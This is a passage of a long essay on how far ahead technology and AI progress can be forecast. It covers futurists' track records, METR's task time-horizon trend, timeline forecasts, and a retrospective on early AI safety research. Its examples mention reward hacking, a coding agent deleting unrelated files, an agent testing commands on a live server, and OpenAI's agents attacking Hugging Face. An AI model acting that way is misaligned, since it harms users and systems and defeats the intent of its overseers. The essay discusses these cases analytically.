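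For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a great deal about the future but were famous for their stories, so he was not selecting people for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction.

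Asimov got 44% of 52 predictions right, Clarke 47% of 277 and Heinlein 32% of 60, counting only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and that Arb could mark right or wrong. On the predictions Arb rated as difficult, they were right 48%, 58% and 6% of the time, respectively. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, with a human expedition in preparation. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

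Karnofsky thinks this record is mediocre but far from hopeless. He argues that today's forecasts of transformative AI involve much more work than these writers put in, and would deserve attention even if they were no more accurate. That is a fair reply to the claim that long-range prediction is always worthless. But a hit rate near 50% is impressive only if well-informed people at the time would have thought the predictions unlikely. Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty, but the raters already knew what had happened. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark and that readers may judge the predictions differently.

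The writers also gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out their Brier scores, which depend on confidence as well as accuracy. About 45% of the 1967 forecasts that Albright studied, from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, were accurate. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. If they had been 90% confident in every forecast, their Brier score would have been 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, a better result, so their skill score against that baseline would have been −0.8.

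In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019, so his accuracy can be compared at ten and twenty years. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil is known for bold predictions, so a more cautious forecaster's accuracy might have declined less.

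### Why there is no single number

Muehlhauser looked for studies that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found none without serious flaws. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A scorer could mark this right or wrong depending on whether they count a chess program as a high-IQ machine.

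Precise forecasts can also be hard to score fairly. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated each of several hundred long-range forecasts as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations on Earth would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong because those antennas were already in place in 1972.

Scoring rules explain at least some of the large differences between studies. Kott and Perconti contrast their average of 0.76 with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would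 have marked this right because the weapon existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would have marked it wrong because it came 15 years early and their rule allowed only seven and a half.

There are also very few long-range forecasts to score. The nuclear results depend on three countries that changed status. Kott and Perconti cite a study of mental health care in which forecasters looking thirty years ahead were right about 13 of 18 scenarios. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

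Even perfect studies would find different horizons for different subjects. Tetlock and colleagues consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, whereas most national borders don't change in that time. But if a variable never changes, nobody can beat a reference forecast of no change. Forecasters can show long-range skill only on variables that change, but slowly, so Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years.

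### A technology without precedent

The nuclear specialists' horizon does not apply to the arrival of transformative AI. In 1997, they could study countries that had already built bombs and others that had abandoned the attempt. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt its existence was under threat. Nobody can test a similar list of questions for transformative AI, because there are no past cases. Forecasters also have no direct base rate, so they have to borrow one from other technologies, and their measured skill will depend on which technologies they choose.

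Forecasts of slow-moving things that affect AI may be more reliable. Building an advanced chip industry takes years and requires equipment that few companies make, so a specialist might predict which countries will have one in ten years, much as nuclear specialists predicted which countries would have bombs. Such a forecast would help someone planning export controls, even if it did little to show when transformative AI will arrive.

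As in other fields, it is probably also easier to predict that an AI capability will exist than when it will appear. A planner should have more confidence that AI will be able to do a certain task by 2040 than that it will first do so in 2034. But this distinction helps most when forecasters already know what technology to ask about, as they did with precision-guided mortar rounds, and it does not help them foresee possibilities they haven't thought of.

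Averaging several people's forecasts also helped in both of the subjects that Tetlock and colleagues studied, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging partly cancels out people's random errors, and it should do the same for forecasts about a new technology. But it cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares, and experts on a technology without precedent may have learned the same mistaken assumptions from one another.

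If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% chance in each five-year period therefore becomes about 41% over 25 years. Most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods more slowly than this formula implies. The formula can help check AI timelines, but a constant chance is a doubtful assumption for a technology that is improving quickly.

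A good track record may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with 13% among the other participants. No one did, so the specialists had better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the same forecasts, made for the same reasons, would have given the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions, worse than the others' 0.73.

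Forecasts of transformative AI have the same problem. Until it arrives, people who give it almost no chance of coming soon will score better than people who give it 10%, regardless of whose reasoning is better.

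## How far ahead can AI progress be forecast?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but every few months researchers measure what AI systems can do, so forecasters can extend those trends and check the results. People who gave arrival dates a few years ago have also had time to revise them. We can therefore estimate how far ahead AI progress can be forecast in three rough ways: from how quickly extrapolations of a trend diverge, from how earlier AI forecasts turned out, and from how much forecasters revise their own dates in a year.

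### How errors in a trend grow

The most thoroughly tested account of how trend forecasts go wrong comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which uses the price histories of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. It models the logarithm of each technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Later years do not undo the shock, so if a silicon shortage leaves solar panels 20% more expensive than the trend implied, the next year's fall in price starts from that higher level.

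A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* years of data and extends it *t* years into the future. The variance of the forecast error is then

K² × (t + t²/m)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The *t* inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The *t*²/*m* comes from having estimated the drift wrongly, because the same mistake is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two parts are equal when *t* equals *m*. Someone who looks further ahead than their data go back should therefore worry more about having the wrong trend than about bad luck along the way. Forecasters also have to estimate *K*, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This matters only when the record is short.

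For solar panels, *K* was 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for a ten-year forecast, so a typical forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.7.

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and forecast from only the previous six years of data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts that looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to persist, with one bad year making another more likely. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula fitted well. The simple formula gives a chance of about 1% that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, while the corrected one gives about 5%.

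The study has two lessons for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, so old data were worth keeping. Second, technologies that improved faster were less predictable. *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost, and ranged from 0.02 for milk to 0.83 for DNA sequencing, which improved fastest.

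The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last, and would probably have made larger errors.

### Extending METR's trend

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI ability. Its measure is the *task time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. (This is a measure of difficulty, unrelated to the foresight horizon or to how long an AI system can run unattended.)

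In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, mostly in software. The task time horizon had risen from about three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. METR found that the horizon doubled every 88.6 days for models released since 2024, every 130.8 days for those released since 2023, and every 196.5 days for those released since 2019. The last figure relies on older estimates for the earliest models.

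The table extends each fit from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. These figures are simple arithmetic and not forecasts by METR.

| Data used | Doubling time | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 250 hours | 3,300 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 1,800 hours | 85,000 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 28,000 hours | 8.5 million hours |

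The fastest and slowest extrapolations differ by a factor of about 5 after one year, 110 after three and 2,500 after five. At about 2,000 hours a year, 8.5 million hours is more than 4,000 years of full-time work. It is hard to say what a single task of that length would be, because METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people could not easily split up and do in parallel.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives another estimate of the spread. Since 2019, the logarithm of the task time horizon has grown by about 1.29 a year, which would put *K* at about 1 on their line. With seven years of data, a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 3 after one year, 8 after three and 19 after five. The typical error would stay within a factor of two for only about five months, compared with nearly fifteen years for solar panels.

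This calculation applies their results far outside the cases they studied. METR measures ability rather than cost, and even DNA sequencing improved by only 0.84 a year. METR describes its long-run trend as smooth, which suggests a *K* below 1, but persistent shocks and the short record would both make the errors larger. The version of the formula with an estimated *K* needs more than three yearly changes, so it cannot be used for the trend since 2024.

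The trends disagree much less when the difference is measured in years. On the fast trend, AI systems will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working year about two years after Opus 4.5. On the slow trend, this happens about four and a half years after Opus 4.5. The slow trend takes 2.2 times as long to reach any given task length. Someone who knew which task length mattered, and that the trend would hold, could predict the date to within a few years.

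### How good the measurements are

METR revised its estimates of recent models' task time horizons within weeks. As METR (2026) explained in March, a statistical mistake had inflated the estimates by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut some estimates by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling and moves the date of any milestone by one to two months.

METR's task suite has only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR therefore considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours with all the tasks, but just over 7 hours without the publicly available ones. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how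 long the others would take them.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range equals about eleven months of progress on the fast trend and two years on the slow one. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

Better statistics cannot fully correct for a test that has become too easy. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but in its February progress report it described the new suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May it warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The slowest extrapolation in the table passes 16 hours in less than a year.

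Time horizon may also be an uneven unit of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly increased with length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easier range, so the trend since 2023 combines easy progress with harder progress, and a straight line fitted to both may not predict future progress well.

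In November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

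One likely reason is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The trend is therefore most reliable for work that a computer can check, and how far that progress carries over to other work is an open question.

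### Forecasts that have come due

Early predictions of human-level AI had a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala collected them for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) and found that experts' predicted dates looked much like those of non-experts, and much like those in older predictions that had already failed. Most of the predictions they collected rested on personal judgement.

Recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and scores forecasting tournaments, asked superforecasters and AI specialists when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups thought it unlikely by 2025, and the superforecasters thought it less likely than the specialists did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This shows that skill at forecasting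 world events doesn't automatically carry over to AI, though one result can't establish a general bias.

Something similar happened in November 2026, when METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by the company's index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. If AI accounted for just half of the extra speed, the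 factor would be about 1.45, still above his range.

The scenario *AI 2027* is harder to score. Kokotajlo reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found events moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, though the scenario's writers did the grading themselves.

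Other observers rate the scenario very differently. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding about Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the scenario was wildly optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he estimates that the original scenario overstated the length of research tasks that AI completes in real workplaces by more than a hundredfold. These judgements can all be right, because they concern different things: the events of 2025, the speed of research at one company, and the length of tasks that AI can do reliably. A scenario that combines these will usually be too fast on some and too slow on others, so a single grade for its accuracy is rather arbitrary.

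### How far forecasters move their dates

Kokotajlo's April update also shows how quickly an informed forecaster's dates can change. One milestone he tracks is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months, his median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

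They revised their forecasts partly because METR's new suite showed a faster trend and newly tested models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks of about three years with 80% reliability, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of the revision came from a new judgement about the target, which could not have been settled by measuring the trend.

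Forecasts have changed more over longer periods. In his essay for Forethought, Ord discusses a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that tracks forecasts of AGI on the prediction website Metaculus. In five years, the average predicted wait fell from about 50 years to about 5, so the expected date moved some 40 years earlier, or eight years for each year that passed. In surveys of AI researchers, estimates of how long it would take for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers also became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023.

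Good forecasters can make large revisions. Someone with a wide distribution should expect to learn a lot and should move their median when they do. Eighteen months is also small compared with Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which covers more than twenty years. But good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will move next. Five years of movement towards earlier dates suggests that Metaculus forecasters either reacted too slowly to the evidence or met an unusually long run of surprises. Kokotajlo's median has moved in both directions. It was 2027 a few years ago, then became later, and has now become earlier again.

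### What today's distributions say

Published medians are for different events, so they are hard to compare. The table gives four, all as Ord reported them in 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 2032 | Not stated |
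| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | About 2029 to 2126 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Not stated |

Ord does not date Kokotajlo's forecast, so it may come from before the April revision. Their medians are eight years apart partly because their definitions differ. Kokotajlo forecasts an ability, which an AI company could in principle confirm in a laboratory. Ord's definition also includes an effect on the world, which could come years after the ability. Even Kokotajlo gives different dates for the Automated Coder and for expert-level AI.

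Most forecasters who publish a full probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive give a very wide one. When Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. In the surveys of AI researchers, the combined intervals ran from years to centuries. Ord thinks the experts' disagreement is a reason for everyone else to keep a wide distribution, because it would be presumptuous to assume that one expert is right and the others are wrong.

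The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the forecasts. Ord cites Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who observed that "short" timelines once meant ten to twenty years and "long" ones more than thirty. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years. A planner who reads an old argument about "long timelines" needs to check which dates the term referred to.

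Near-term progress on a benchmark is much easier to forecast than the arrival of transformative AI. METR's fast and slow trends give dates only about two and a half years apart for when AI will handle tasks that take a person a working year. Ord's interval for transformative AI is nearly a century wide, so uncertainty about the doubling time can explain little of it. The rest must come from uncertainty about other questions, such as whether the trend will last, what length of task would be enough for transformative AI, and how much transformative AI depends on abilities that METR doesn't measure.

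This comparison is uneven, because the trends make no allowance for a slowdown, and a realistic benchmark forecast would have a wider range. But forecasters can find out within a few months that a benchmark trend has slowed, and adjust, whereas they get no such feedback on where the threshold for transformative AI lies until an AI system crosses it.

### From ability to effects

An employer or a minister usually wants to know how AI will affect work and institutions, and even a perfect forecast of METR's measure would not be enough to predict that. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and changing goals. In METR's research, AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

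Data from AI companies show how large the gap between benchmark results and real work can be. Naam estimates that AI completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind with 80% reliability. He used figures on internal tasks that the companies published in autumn 2026, and his OpenAI estimate already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Part of this gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced colleague can work several times faster. METR's researchers had guessed at a gap of up to tenfold.

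Naam notes that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. On METR's two trends, that would take between 20 months and three and a half years. His stronger point is that the gap seems to be widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

Progress looks much better at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This rapid improvement on long tasks is relevant when a person will check the work, but replacing that person requires reliability, which has grown slowly. A forecast of AI's effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on whether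 employers need AI to assist workers who check its output or to replace them.

The effects also vary within a single company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A general score would not have predicted this pattern. At Anthropic, according to the Indian Express, people who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Self-reports are a weak measure of productivity, but we would also expect this gap if some parts of research speed up much less than others.

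Events can quickly change institutions in ways that trends in AI capabilities don't describe. OpenAI recorded a 77% increase in research effort on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, with faster growth after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A forecaster who knew all of that year's benchmark scores in advance would have had little reason to predict the attack or its effect on OpenAI's staffing.

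However, some broad effects have followed steady trends. Kokotajlo notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold each year, even after passing $10 billion. Revenue adds up the decisions of many customers, so individual surprises partly cancel out. An analyst could have forecast it a year ahead more accurately than the date of transformative AI. The claim that effects are the hardest thing to foresee is therefore probably true of particular jobs, laws and companies, but less convincing for totals such as revenue or spending on chips. No one has scored enough forecasts of AI's effects to settle the matter.

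### Can research lengthen the horizon?

Meteorologists learned to forecast further ahead by improving their models and measurements, and AI forecasters might do the same. Few plans would change if people learned that transformative AI would arrive in 2035 rather than 2038, so the most useful research may be on what drives AI progress and what it will affect, which would change more of them.

It would help to know whether progress in AI software will come mainly from good ideas or from running many experiments. If ideas matter most, AI systems that can come up with them could speed up research dramatically. If experiments matter most, the supply of computing power could hold progress back, and governments that wanted to slow it would need to focus on chips. It would also help to know how well robots can learn from internet videos and simulations, since data from real robots are scarce and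 expensive. If little of that learning carries over to the physical world, AI could surpass scientists at mental work years before robots could do ordinary physical work, and the economy might be slow to change. Researchers can begin to measure both with today's systems.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is an early test of this approach. With access to Anthropic's unreleased models, METR's researchers detected an acceleration that was much harder to see in public ones. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks removed from the public report, so outsiders cannot check what might slow progress next. Research of this kind may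 let companies forecast further ahead than the governments and funders who also have to plan.

Better data about current AI does not necessarily allow forecasts to reach further ahead. Forecast dates on Metaculus moved by decades even as more data became available every year. New tests soon become too easy for AI systems, and replacing them breaks the continuity with earlier measurements that long-range forecasters need. If AI systems take over more of the research, they may also change the process that produced past trends.

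Farmer and Lafond's formula quantifies this limit. With seven years of data and a *K* of 1, a typical five-year forecast of the task time horizon is wrong by a factor of about 19. Even if researchers knew the underlying rate of progress exactly, shocks over those five years would still make a typical forecast wrong by a factor of about 9. To do better, they would have to foresee some of the shocks, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. Orders and factory plans might give early signs of a shortage, but a new method will often surprise even the people who discover it.

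## Did early work on AI safety and policy stay useful?

In 2016, researchers who worried about AI accidents usually pictured an agent that learned by trial and error in a video game or a robot. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are language models, which first learn to predict text and get their trial-and-error training afterwards. Some work aimed at the older systems has lost most of its value, as we would expect if the argument about foresight is right, but other early work has stayed useful. A training method designed for Atari games now helps shape most chatbots, and the European Union kept most of a draft law that officials wrote before ChatGPT existed.

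Early work can be useful in two senses. Engineers or officials may still use it, which is fairly easy to check. It may also have made AI safer, which is much harder to establish because nobody can see what would have happened without it.

### The problems that researchers listed in 2016

In 2016, Karnofsky listed some technical problems that he argued deserved work however long transformative AI took. They included value learning (getting an AI system to work out what people want), systems that tamper with their own reward, robustness in unfamiliar situations, transparency, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has a certain property). His list is a fairer sample than one drawn up today because he could not have known which work would turn out well.

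Karnofsky's example of a value-learning method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Much of the research on value learning assumed that an AI system would know nothing about human wishes until someone found a way to convey them. Language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text, and can easily explain why a robot should not break a vase to save a few seconds. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had already doubted that human preferences would be especially hard for machines to learn, because engineers were training systems to do other things that nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising faces. A 2026 essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also argues that several earlier worries do not apply to language models, though it guesses that alignment as a whole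 is only 10–20% done. Researchers still have to make AI systems act on what they know about human wishes, and someone has to decide whose wishes count.

Transparency research has had some practical uses. Researchers can identify patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to traits such as flattery, and monitor or suppress them. Formal verification has done worst. Researchers can prove useful properties of small networks, but nobody knows how to state "does not deceive its users" as a theorem about a language model, let alone prove it.

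A month after Karnofsky published his list, he added a link to a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described several of the same problems in more detail. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident. They discussed only systems that learn from rewards or labelled examples, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. The last column of the table gives each problem's counterpart in today's language models.

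| Problem | The cleaning robot | A counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | A coding agent deletes files that have nothing to do with its task |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | A chatbot pads its answers because raters tend to prefer long ones |
| Scalable oversight | Can only rarely ask people whether it threw away something they wanted | A model writes more code than anyone has time to check |
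| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | An agent in training tries out commands on a live server |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits on a factory floor | A model trained mostly on English instructions receives one in another language |

Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI agents and their surroundings grew more complex, and it is now a routine engineering problem. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) has a chapter on training a language model too hard on an imperfect measure of quality, so that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. A standard defence is to penalise the model for drifting too far from the version before this stage of training.

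Their proposed remedies have a more mixed record. They made ten suggestions for preventing reward hacking and five for limiting side effects. One was to penalise a robot for its "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. They recognised that this measure can understate a robot's impact. A button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. Empowerment penalties are not among the main methods in Lambert's book, though the book is about training and leaves out many other safeguards.

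Simpler ideas held up better. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward, so that people would need to judge only a small part of what the system did. This became the basis of chatbot training. They also suggested building systems from parts that check one another, and developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers.

The problem statements also had gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with accidents involving real AI systems. It argues that the original definitions, which focus on where the technical process departed from the designer's intentions, leave out much of what causes trouble once organisations use a system. The 2016 list therefore remained useful as a description of faults in AI systems, but it never covered all the harm they might do.

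### Learning from human preferences

The idea of predicting human judgements soon became a working method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a good backflip. Their method runs three processes at once:

1. An agent acts in a game or a simulated robot body, and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
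2. People watch pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and supplies the predicted reward.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the two scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first clip is

e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting new comparisons as the agent learned, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

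This method was not designed for today's language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind those models, in the same month. Yet OpenAI had to change little to apply the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for a first round of training, then ranked answers from the model. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on the reward model.

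OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

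By 2022, OpenAI had replaced the reinforcement-learning algorithms of 2017 with a newer one. In 2023, other researchers found a way to train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, most innovation has since moved to training on tasks that a program can check. Learning from human preferences is now one stage among several, used mainly for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to define. But the method is still a standard part of training after nine years, which makes it a clear exception to the rule that specific early work goes to waste.

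Whether early safety work made AI safer is disputed. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at OpenAI from 2021, argues that it mainly sped up the development of more capable AI. He points out that safety researchers meant to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities, but helped to produce ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano had hoped to combine many systems that imitate people into one that was more capable and still safe. In Ngo's account, the engineering work soon lost its connection to that design and continued without it. Ngo complains that researchers achieved nearly the opposite of what they intended, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

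Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, citing a small InstructGPT model that beat one more than a hundred times its size. He takes the larger model to have been trained on good examples, but Ouyang and colleagues report the result for the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The result therefore does not show what training on human comparisons added. The same paper reports that InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on examples, which supports Ngo better. Even this does not show that ChatGPT needed the human comparisons to have the effect it did, because a product can be popular without being the best version its makers could have built.

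### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, took a much more abstract approach in the 2010s. Its agent foundations programme studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners. One result concerned two computer programs playing a game in which each does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. If the programs can read each other's code, each can cooperate if it can prove that the other will, and under the right conditions both proofs succeed. Another project worked out how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved or disproved.

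MIRI's researchers did not tie their work on agent foundations to any method of building AI, so it should have held up well as the technology changed. But they assumed that understanding ideal reasoning would help people make real AI systems safe. Developers then built powerful AI by training huge networks on text, without first working out a theory of reasoning. In the comments on Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one of the programme's first contributors wrote that agent foundations was an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, but that he saw little connection between it and the AI systems now in development. MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024.

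Ngo thinks this verdict is premature. He argues that physics and biology also looked too messy for a simple theory before Newton and Darwin, and that very few people have seriously tried to find one for intelligence. He now hopes such a theory could help align neural networks that developers built without it. Another commenter thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for a neat theory without absurd simplifications. Ngo's examples are all fields where people found a simple theory, though he accepts that attempts in some other fields have failed. There is no good way yet to tell whether agent foundations is mistaken or just at an early stage.

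Ngo also makes the more practical argument that the programme did little harm when it failed. MIRI began with theory and did not spend large sums on building systems it didn't understand, so it mainly lost its researchers' time. But Wei Dai, who took part in the early discussions, says MIRI's longer-term plan was to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team, which would have been far riskier than proving theorems. Ngo suspects that Dai overstates how firm this plan was.

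### The European AI Act

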